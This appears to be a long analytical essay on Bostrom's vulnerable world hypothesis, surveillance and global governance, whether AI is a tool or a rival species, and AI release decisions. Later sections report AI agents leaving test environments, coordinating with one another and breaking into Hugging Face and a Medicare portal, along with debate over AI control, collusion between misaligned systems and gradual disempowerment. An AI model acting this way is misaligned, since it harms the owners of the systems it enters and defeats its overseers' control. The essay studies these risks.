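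The history of the atomic bomb shows what he means by luck. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking off his annoyance. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass would have been enough to make one.

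In that history, Szilard cannot keep the secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea. If the government closes every physics department, the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger is, and some work it out. Confiscating the materials fails too, since broken glass lies everywhere and civilisation depends on metal. Some people destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon their cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under strict surveillance, with execution on the spot for anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, they fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

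The *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb was less dangerous than its opponents feared, partly because readers would still have needed a large industry to build the weapon. In Bostrom's imagined history, a similar article would have enabled every reader to build a nuclear weapon without one.

### What makes the world vulnerable

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

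- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

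Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks such disasters would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

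He describes four kinds of vulnerability, each of which calls for a different response:

| Bostrom's name for it | How devastation happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people deliberately use a weapon that almost anyone can make | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | A great many people each do slight damage because it benefits them | National rules, and a global authority that makes every state adopt them |
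| Surprising strangelets | People use a technology that they wrongly believe to be safe | Caution by everyone able to use it |

The Trinity test only partly fits the last group. Bostrom supposes that the physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and would have needed ten years to settle the question. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A disaster would then have come from rivalry as much as from a mistake, and more careful calculation would not have prevented it.

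### Why Bostrom thinks weaker measures would fail

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He prefers to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, scientists could avoid work on a cheaper laser method of enriching uranium while improving the detection of disease outbreaks. This approach gains time, but it cannot solve the problem if a weapon has no practical defence, and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

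Reducing the number of potential attackers would help surprisingly little. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that nothing would deter. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is

10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 8,000 people

If everyone willing to destroy a city did so, civilisation would not survive. Better education or mental health care might reduce the number of such people to 4,000, but that would still be far too many if a single attacker could release a germ that killed billions. Since nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, Bostrom guesses that halving the group would cut the overall risk by only 5% or 10%.

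The police would therefore have to be almost perfect. Suppose that each of the 8,000 people makes one attempt to release such a germ, and that the police stop each attempt with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that they stop every one is

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

To have a 90% chance of stopping every attempt, the police could miss only about one in 76,000. But nobody has measured how many people would make such an attempt, and the need for near-perfect surveillance depends heavily on that number. If it were one person in a billion, there would be eight attackers, and police who stopped 99.9% of attempts would have a 99% chance of stopping them all.

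### Freedom tags

To show what such policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers.

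If the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, Bostrom writes, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of its economic output. For eight billion people, that would be

$140 × 8 × 10⁹ = $1.12 trillion a year

The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and Bostrom does not break it down. He thinks that at this price the system would probably pay for itself by reducing crime.

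A cruder alternative would be to imprison anyone who, on unreliable evidence, seemed to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. At that threshold, 99 out of every 100 prisoners would be innocent, so to catch 8,000 plotters, governments might have to lock up nearly 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom predicts that the public would accept roughly this ratio after losing a few great cities, though he does not recommend it.

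National surveillance alone would not prevent war between states, and one state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore adds a global authority that could disarm states, inspect them and perhaps keep nuclear weapons of its own. It could also compel them to police their people. If one germ could kill billions, he writes, a country that refused to do so because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He notes that, under his hypothesis, a single superpower could impose the arrangement on everyone else, and that the authority need not always use fully legitimate means. He considers what would work and leaves open who would have the right to do it.

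Bostrom claims to have found only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not say that anyone should build this system, and he chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could misuse it. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as doing background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

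Bostrom is less cautious about timing, and suggests building the capability for surveillance in advance but using it far below its full extent at first. A laboratory might publish a result that a blogger then turns into instructions for mass murder, and governments might have only days or hours to respond. Because a surveillance system would take years to build, it would have to exist before anyone knew of the danger.

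### The danger of a ready-made tyranny

Bostrom himself lists many of the dangers. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, majorities could force their beliefs on everyone, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything provocative. If a harmful ideology took control of a world government, political progress might end, because no other country would be free to show that a better system was possible. He uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system of control that a future ruler would only have to switch on.

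In The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders asks who would regulate the regulators. He argues that politics rewards arrogance, and that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have. His main example supposes that research funded by the American government caused the Covid-19 pandemic, which nobody has established. The anthrax and smallpox lapses at American government laboratories in 2014 support his point better, since official control did not prevent them. States' record of killing is also evidence against giving them more power, but individuals have killed fewer people partly because they lacked the means, which a black ball would give them in Bostrom's scenario.

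The most detailed criticism comes from Cremer and Kemp (2021), two researchers who study existential risk, one of them at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that the fear of extinction is a perfect excuse for emergency powers, which governments often keep after the emergency has passed. They point out that 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which widened official powers of surveillance and detention. The threat of nuclear war had already led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That may not show that the powers caused the deaths, since governments may also use more of them when a rescue is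 going badly.

They add that those who control surveillance are often the ones developing dangerous technologies, namely armed forces, powerful states and large technology firms. Making every citizen wear a tag would not stop a government that monitors the tags from running its own weapons programme.

Cremer and Kemp call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", but he does not go that far. Their claim that his article was more than a thought experiment is better supported, because he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and promoted its ideas in a TED talk that had more than 2.5 million views.

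Cremer and Kemp's deeper objection is that a small group of experts has too much influence over which risks everyone should take. The field's main centres are at a few elite universities and around San Francisco, and much of its money comes from billionaires. Many of its leading thinkers also regard a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. Most people might not share that view, and those who don't have less reason to prefer surveillance to a ban on the most dangerous research. As evidence that bans can work, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against altering the weather for military purposes, which seems to have curtailed such research.

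They want citizens' assemblies to discuss policies on extreme risks, and the wider public to approve those policies. They argue that groups with varied ways of thinking make fewer mistakes than small groups of experts, and that democracies have a better record of preventing famine. But voters can be frightened too. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and Bostrom expects strong public support for universal surveillance after an attack. A majority might vote for a surveillance system that later voters could not remove.

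### Who could run it

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, considers similar controls for AI. Thierer, the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation, calls global surveillance "both highly unworkable and dangerous". He asks who would set it up, pay for it and run it, and sees little chance that the United Nations could persuade every government to open its laboratories to constant inspection. He warns that researchers might abandon useful projects, including some that would make the world safer, for fear of losing trade secrets or displeasing officials. He also expects some states to cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a huge scale.

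If nobody could build a worldwide surveillance system, the whole world could not be oppressed by one, but governments might still build part of it. That part could be strong enough to control their own citizens, yet leave gaps where a hostile state or group could make the weapon. People would then lose their freedom without gaining much protection.

Thierer prefers constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, backed by informal rules. His Soviet example also counts against this approach, since a state that breaks a treaty is unlikely to obey a voluntary rule. He accepts, however, that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary regulation.

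### Whether faster invention would be safer

Some defenders of Enlightenment values, by which they mean political liberty and technological progress, think that Bostrom has the remedy backwards. Inventions can make one another safe. Better vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could turn a deadly germ into a manageable one, so a society that invents quickly spends less time without a defence. Suppose that a new weapon has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe until someone finds an antidote. If that takes ten years, the total risk is

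1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If progress is twice as fast and it takes five years, the risk falls to about 10%.

They also fear that a world surveillance state would create the dangers it was meant to prevent. To stay in power, it would want powerful weapons and AI able to monitor billions of people. It might also suppress useful inventions that could strengthen its opponents.

The case for speed assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote and that people survive long enough to find it. A germ that killed most people within weeks would leave no time to find one. Laws, treaties and hospitals also improve more slowly than machines, so faster invention could leave them further behind. The objection to the surveillance state is stronger because it doesn't depend on these assumptions.

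### The argument applied to the overseer

A worldwide tyranny that never ended would itself be an existential catastrophe. Most of what brought down past tyrannies would not work against it. Universal surveillance would expose guards and citizens who planned to resist, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and when a ruler died, successors would inherit the system.

The case against a laboratory releasing a new organism unilaterally therefore also applies to a superpower imposing the surveillance system on the world. The system would endanger everyone, a mistake might be impossible to correct, and no state has everyone's consent to take that risk.

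Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that governments would rush into during a crisis. This is plausible only if the careful builders keep control, and he concedes that even a well-run system might inspire copies without the same safeguards. He also argues that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Let a be the amount by which the system lowers the probability of devastation, and t the amount by which it raises the probability of permanent tyranny. If D and T are the harms of devastation and tyranny, the system does more good than harm when

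aD > tT

Suppose that worldwide surveillance lowers the risk of devastation by nine percentage points and raises the risk of permanent tyranny by two. It is then worth building unless the tyranny is more than 4.5 times as bad as the devastation. Few people would think tyranny that much worse than extinction. But if devastation means that 15% of people die and the rest recover, a tyranny that oppressed every later generation could easily be more than 4.5 times as bad. Bostrom's low bar for devastation makes his hypothesis more likely to be true, but it weakens the case for a remedy that people cannot undo.

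### What limits would be enough

Safeguards should protect people's power to remove an overseer, so that its mistakes need not be permanent. The magazine New Humanist, writing about AI, suggests that laws should be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It criticises the European Union's AI Act, which requires periodic reviews, for setting no firm expiry dates that would force legislators to reconsider the law.

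An expiry date requires those who want to keep a power to make the case for it, but frightened or complacent legislators can still renew it. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Cameras also remain in place when a law lapses, so ending a worldwide system would have to include disabling the equipment as well as ending the legal authority to use it.

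Courts could require evidence before officials watched or detained anyone. In an emergency that lasted only hours, officials could act first and justify themselves to a judge within days. Judges would have to insist on an estimate of how likely the feared disaster was, which Judge Warren did not do in the *Progressive* case. Judges would also need protection from the government they were judging, which would be hard to guarantee if that government ruled the whole world.

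Bostrom's main safeguard is to divide power. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. In one version, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous recording, and the authorities learn who is in it only if at least ten of them want an investigation. Suppose that five bodies must agree, and that a tyrant has a 10% chance of gaining control of each. If these chances are independent, the probability that the tyrant controls all five is

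0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But the system would also record the private lives of the people who ran these bodies. Whoever gained access to the recordings could blackmail or arrest them one after another, so the chances would not be independent. Exempting them from surveillance would solve this problem but leave a few powerful people unwatched.

Publicity would help people notice abuse. Officials could not publish the recipe for a weapon, but they could report how many people they had watched and arrested, and how many of them turned out to be innocent. Independent inspectors would have to check the figures.

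Narrow controls can meet these conditions much more easily. An agency that licenses DNA suppliers has no power to imprison the opposition, and a legislature can abolish it. Such agencies could do a great deal against dangers that still require rare skills or equipment, such as mirror bacteria, but little against a weapon that anyone could make from household materials. Surveillance might stop that weapon, but only if no country could switch the system off, and people might then be unable to remove whoever runs it. Bostrom thinks clever design could make a system both effective and hard to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

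## Whether advanced AI is a tool or a rival species

Bostrom's surveillance system would watch for people who misuse a technology, but some people fear that advanced AI could also act against humanity on its own. If AI is a tool, it has an owner who can switch it off and may be able to pay for the damage it does, so the usual methods of public oversight may be enough. If it is becoming more like a rival species, it could subjugate humanity. The case for exceptional oversight of AI depends largely on which description is more accurate.

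### From Butler's machines to Russell's gorillas

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that people were creating their own successors by constantly improving their machines. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and urged people to destroy every machine before that happened, though it is unclear how seriously he meant this. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which develops the idea. Turing thought that machines able to think would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

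In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas share ancestors with humans and now survive only if people let them. The comparison is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't help much in answering it. Gorillas did not design humans and had no chance to test them first, and evolution gave humans a drive to survive and multiply that a machine may lack.

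### Gil's conditions for a rival species

The technology investor Elad Gil distinguishes technology-level risks from species-level risks. At the technology level, AI is a tool that people misuse or that malfunctions. It might sway an election, shut down a power grid or help someone create a pandemic virus. Gil thinks humanity would survive all of these, because in the worst case people could shut down every data centre and start again. At the species level, AI competes with people for land, energy and minerals, and could kill everyone.

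He describes two developments that could turn AI from a tool into a rival, and thinks that the second might be enough without the first:

1. AI writes its own code and makes improved copies of itself, so it begins to evolve.
2. Robots become good enough to build their own factories and more robots, so AI no longer needs people to act in the physical world.

Evolution could favour AI that seizes resources even if nobody designed it to. Suppose that one copy in a million belongs to a greedy variety that multiplies 10% faster each month than the rest. If nobody removes it, it makes up half of all copies after n months, where

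1.1ⁿ = 10⁶

so n is about 145, or twelve years. But today companies decide which models to copy, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed, and they can delete the rest. Gil's argument applies only if AI starts to copy itself without permission, or if people find it too costly to refuse.

Without robots, AI would need people to keep the power on and would not outlast them. Gil therefore regards giving AI physical bodies as a step that could not be reversed. He lists a ban on advanced robotics among the possible defences, although it would deprive people of robot surgeons and cheaper houses.

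The boundary between Gil's two levels is less clear than he suggests. Someone could use AI purely as a tool to design something like a mirror bacterium, which might leave nobody alive to restart the data centres. A superintelligence that still needed human workers could also rule them through money, persuasion or threats, so subjugation could come before advanced robots. But Gil's test, whether people could shut the system down and recover, is useful because it concerns the power to correct mistakes, and people can apply it without deciding whether a machine is alive.

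### Buterin's new type of mind

In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also argues that AI is unlike earlier inventions. Fortune (2023) reported that the essay responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin believes that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade's delay is extremely harmful, but he makes an exception for AI. His reason, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), is that AI is "a new type of mind" with a serious chance of becoming "the new apex species on the planet". Few things in history belong to that class, so the good record of other inventions is weak evidence about AI.

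Buterin fears extinction, but he also doubts that people would like the futures in which they survived. He looked for a description of a world with superintelligent AI that he would want to live in, and considered the Culture, a civilisation in Iain Banks's novels where people live in luxury and machines called Minds are in charge. He objects that its humans are pawns of the Minds. He thinks competition would push real societies the same way, because those that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. Machines might also persuade people to free them. He compares this to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and expects that the adult could persuade the child to sign a release.

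The physicist Michael Nielsen finds this plausible but too sweeping. Chess is highly competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet a person still holds the world championship because the rules exclude machines. Everyone accepts those rules because the point is to find the best human player. But few customers care whether a human manages their pension fund, and no neutral authority can stop an army from using AI. The chess example shows that competition need not push people aside if everyone obeys a rule that keeps machines out, which supports some form of oversight.

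Buterin opposes giving that oversight to a central authority. He distrusts plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", and would rather speed up technologies that help people defend themselves. He also worries about AI that obeys its owner. A dictator today needs soldiers who will carry out his orders, but one with an army of robots would not. Even as a tool, AI might make him as hard for his subjects to remove as a rival species.

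### The case for treating AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the label does not imply that AI is trivial. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that he expects AI to transform society over decades, not months or years, and that people can shape how it does so.

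Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because an invention has little effect until companies turn it into products and organisations learn to use them. This takes longer where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. If AI has to work reliably in minor jobs before people trust it with important ones, they will have time to discover its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, for example by auditing it before use and monitoring it afterwards.

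Narayanan and Kapoor also think that estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can work out the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and research could settle the matter. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good objection to a ban that rests on one group's forecast. But a company that builds dangerous AI also relies on such a belief, namely that people will be able to control it, and everyone bears the consequences if the company is wrong.

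Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand and respond to unexpected harm, over nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They admit that policymakers face a dilemma, because nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market and make ordinary harms worse if AI is a normal technology. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) adds that AI able to design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against it, so holding AI back might remove a defence against other catastrophes.

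### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, answered these arguments in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may hesitate over a sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The group also doubts that people will rely on AI only after it has been shown to work. Shortly before the group wrote the paper, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept using it.

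The main disagreement is about AI that does AI research. The group expected this to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years that would produce systems far beyond human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automation. They had also argued that chance limits how well anyone can do some tasks, such as forecasting elections, and that people are already near the limit. The group replied that growth can be both gradual and extremely fast, and that nothing sets the limit at the human level, since each generation's geniuses surpass the last. A reader who broadly agreed with the group said this was weak evidence for runaway growth, because each generation of athletes also runs a little faster than the last, but by shrinking margins.

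The group accepts that auditing and monitoring can work as controls while AI's abilities are close to human ones. Against a superintelligence, the group thinks people would need methods more like those of a spy agency, which has to protect its computers and also make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. The AI equivalent of that second task is alignment, or getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Without alignment, even a defensive AI might not help, because if two rival countries each relied on a misaligned system for protection, the systems might make a deal with each other.

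The group denies that speculative risks form a separate category. Narayanan and Kapoor gave nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk, but two sets of skilled forecasters have given estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differ tenfold. In early 2020, many people also dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as speculation. The group accuses its opponents of treating great uncertainty as safety. That is partly unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor do want society to prepare. But resilience cannot replace prevention if the disaster would leave nobody able to respond.

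The group argues that people should prepare early even if the danger is decades away, just as many now wish they had done for antibiotic resistance. It nevertheless describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about three-quarters allies. Both sides want transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents.

### The agents that left their test environments

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides new evidence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models worked as agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. They left their test environment and, between July 11 and 13, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, where they downloaded four private collections of code. Avcioglu (2026) reports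 in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and made the incident public two days later.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for independent safety tests and disclosure of such incidents to be compulsory, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*.

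Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked its own tests and found 141,006 cases in which models had full internet access by mistake, according to *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (2026). In three of these cases, a model entered a real company's systems. One stopped when it recognised that the target was real, but the other two carried on. That is about one intrusion in 47,000 cases, but at the same rate a million similar tests would produce about 21.

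Other cases did not involve hacking tests. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI research agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal after the site refused it access. They found no evidence that it had reached personal information, according to The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reported that, even before the Hugging Face incident, the nonprofit evaluator METR had documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

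These events do not easily fit the simplest idea of a tool, because an ordinary tool does not bypass its owner's restrictions. *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test with reduced safeguards, but rejects the defence that they were only doing what they were told. It argues that misalignment would look exactly like this, with a system pursuing its assigned goal by means that nobody wanted. On this view, AI can be dangerous without being conscious or wishing anyone harm.

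But escaping control does not by itself make software a rival species. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, describes a program that a student released in 1988. It copied itself onto some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and nobody thinks it had a mind. The agents in the 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia were not a rival species by Gil's test either, because they did not control factories or power supplies, and people could still investigate, repair the damage and tighten the rules. OpenAI promised stricter isolation and monitoring. But it had taken a week to notice the intrusion, which suggests that more capable agents could do much greater harm before anyone stopped them.

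What drove the agents is still in dispute. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, though it warns that software can do terrible damage without volition. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, supports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection to a widely read description of the agents as "secret AI civilizations". METR wants independent investigators to study the agents' motives, including whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Knowing their motives would help more in deciding whether they are tools or rivals than knowing how many systems they entered. An agent that breaks rules to get a better test score is a dangerous product, but one that breaks them to stay beyond human control would be much closer to a rival.

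Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling the agents rogue draws attention away from the company's own decisions. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. No one has to decide whether an agent has a mind before holding its owner legally responsible. In England and America, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, even though the tiger acts on its own.

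### The normal-technology view after the incidents

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they also wrote that controlling AI agents was not a solved problem, and that control would keep pace with AI's abilities only if companies and governments invested enough in it. This is more guarded than their 2025 statement that people could stay in control without technical breakthroughs.

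That November, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their wider position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which was the AI Futures Project's main concern. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve. They still call resilience the most neglected defence and treat alignment as one defence among many.

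Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) treats a government's action as more extraordinary if it comes before any proven harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features an action has, the stronger its justification must be. The paper is mainly about misuse, where limits on an AI company restrict it because of what others might do. A rule that made OpenAI contain its own agents would restrict the party responsible. If a legislature passed the rule after open debate, it would also follow normal democratic procedures. It would then be extraordinary only in acting before the harm occurred, as drug regulation already does.

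### Barnett's comparison with hunter-gatherers

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AI to become a new class of sapient beings but does not think this justifies stopping it. He argues that major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. The spread of farming brought wars, slavery and the replacement of whole populations. Hunter-gatherers whose cultures died out lost everything that mattered to them, but the wider world went on. Barnett expects most valuable events to happen eventually among digital people, so he thinks treating the end of humanity as the end of the world may come to seem as narrow as treating the end of one tribe that way. He predicts peaceful coexistence and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AI turned violent.

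The fate of hunter-gatherers is a poor model for extinction, although people can mistake the end of their own way of life for the end of everything. Many hunter-gatherers joined farming communities or had children with farmers, and Europeans still carry some of their genes. If AI killed everyone, there would be no human descendants. Farming also spread over thousands of years through countless separate choices, so nobody could have asked the hunter-gatherers for permission. But a few identifiable companies build the most advanced AI, and the people whose world it might end can still object.

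Hunter-gatherers who faced massacre were also right to resist, whatever their attackers' descendants went on to achieve. Barnett calls that violence horrible, but from his inclusive point of view the victims had no special claim to prevent it. The argument also requires that AI systems have experiences that matter. Nobody knows whether they will, and if they do not, nobody would benefit from a world of machines without people.

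Barnett's economic argument is stronger. He cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises growth at least tenfold, and he compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, but one that grows by 30% doubles in less than three. If he is right, a long halt would be enormously expensive, and people would die waiting for new medicines. One critic replied that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, growth would still exceed 5% a year, because people would keep finding uses for the AI they already had. Even very large benefits would not settle who should be allowed to accept the risk.

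### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control to AI systems that never escape or disobey, as Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people some influence even over rulers who care little about them.

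If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, every employer has a reason to use it, and every government has a reason to do the same to avoid falling behind its rivals. Each change makes institutions depend less on people. The effects reinforce one another, since companies run mostly by machines can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. Some oil-rich states already show a mild form of this, as they need little tax from their citizens and give them little say.

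People could lose their influence to AI gradually, without any single step looking dangerous. Suppose 1,000 decisions to adopt AI each remove 0.1% of the influence people have now, and a regulator blocks any decision that would remove more than 1%. The regulator would approve them all, and people would end up with no influence. A ban on unilateral release would not prevent this, because no single release causes the loss. The problem resembles Bostrom's "worse global warming", in which many small harms add up.

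People who still owned the companies and elected the governments could use AI to defend their interests, but only while institutions respected their property and votes. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to do so. Nielsen argues that systems larger than any person already dominate human lives. He observes that people who justify building advanced AI by saying that China might do it first have already handed much of their agency to such a system. If so, the loss of control is a matter of degree, and the question is whether people can still reverse it.

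Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to spread. This is reassuring about a sudden takeover, because slow change would at least give people time to notice what was happening. It is much less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because people as a whole could lose the power to change course even if every AI system remained an obedient tool.

Oversight would have to cover the combined effect of many uses of AI. A public agency could track how much income still goes to human workers and how many official decisions a person can still reverse. Legislatures could also reserve some posts, such as judge and military commander, for people, just as only people can compete for the world chess championship. Competing countries would need similar rules because, if Buterin is right, a country that kept people in charge would otherwise fall behind one that did not.

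## Who decides when an AI model is released

Companies still make most decisions about releasing AI models, although governments have begun to intervene. A company usually starts by training a model and letting its own staff use it. It may then offer the model to customers over the internet while keeping it on computers the company controls. Some companies also publish the model's weights, which lets anyone run it without the company's help. Each step can endanger people who had no say in it, but a company can correct some mistakes much more easily than others.

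### Internal use, services and open weights

The objection to unilateral release applies most clearly to open weights, because the company cannot recall the copies. If someone discovers a month later that the model can help make a weapon, the company can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep it. Safeguards are also easier to defeat, because people who have the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests far more cheaply than they could build a model of their own.

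A company that offers a model as a service can keep correcting it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed risky requests to a less capable model, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models*. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks, and it could switch the model off. But withdrawing a model does not undo what customers have already done with it. If one customer could use the model to design and release a plague within a week, offering the service would be as irreversible as publishing the weights. The objection therefore applies to services too, though it is much weaker when people can repair the harm.

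An AI model can put outsiders at risk even when a company uses it only internally. If the main danger is that customers will misuse the model, keeping it inside the company prevents most of the harm, provided that nobody steals it. But if the model might act on its own, outsiders bear the risk as soon as the company runs it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. Häggström points out that even safety tests expose people to a new model, because the testers have to use it. A model that was dangerously good at manipulating people could begin by manipulating the testers.

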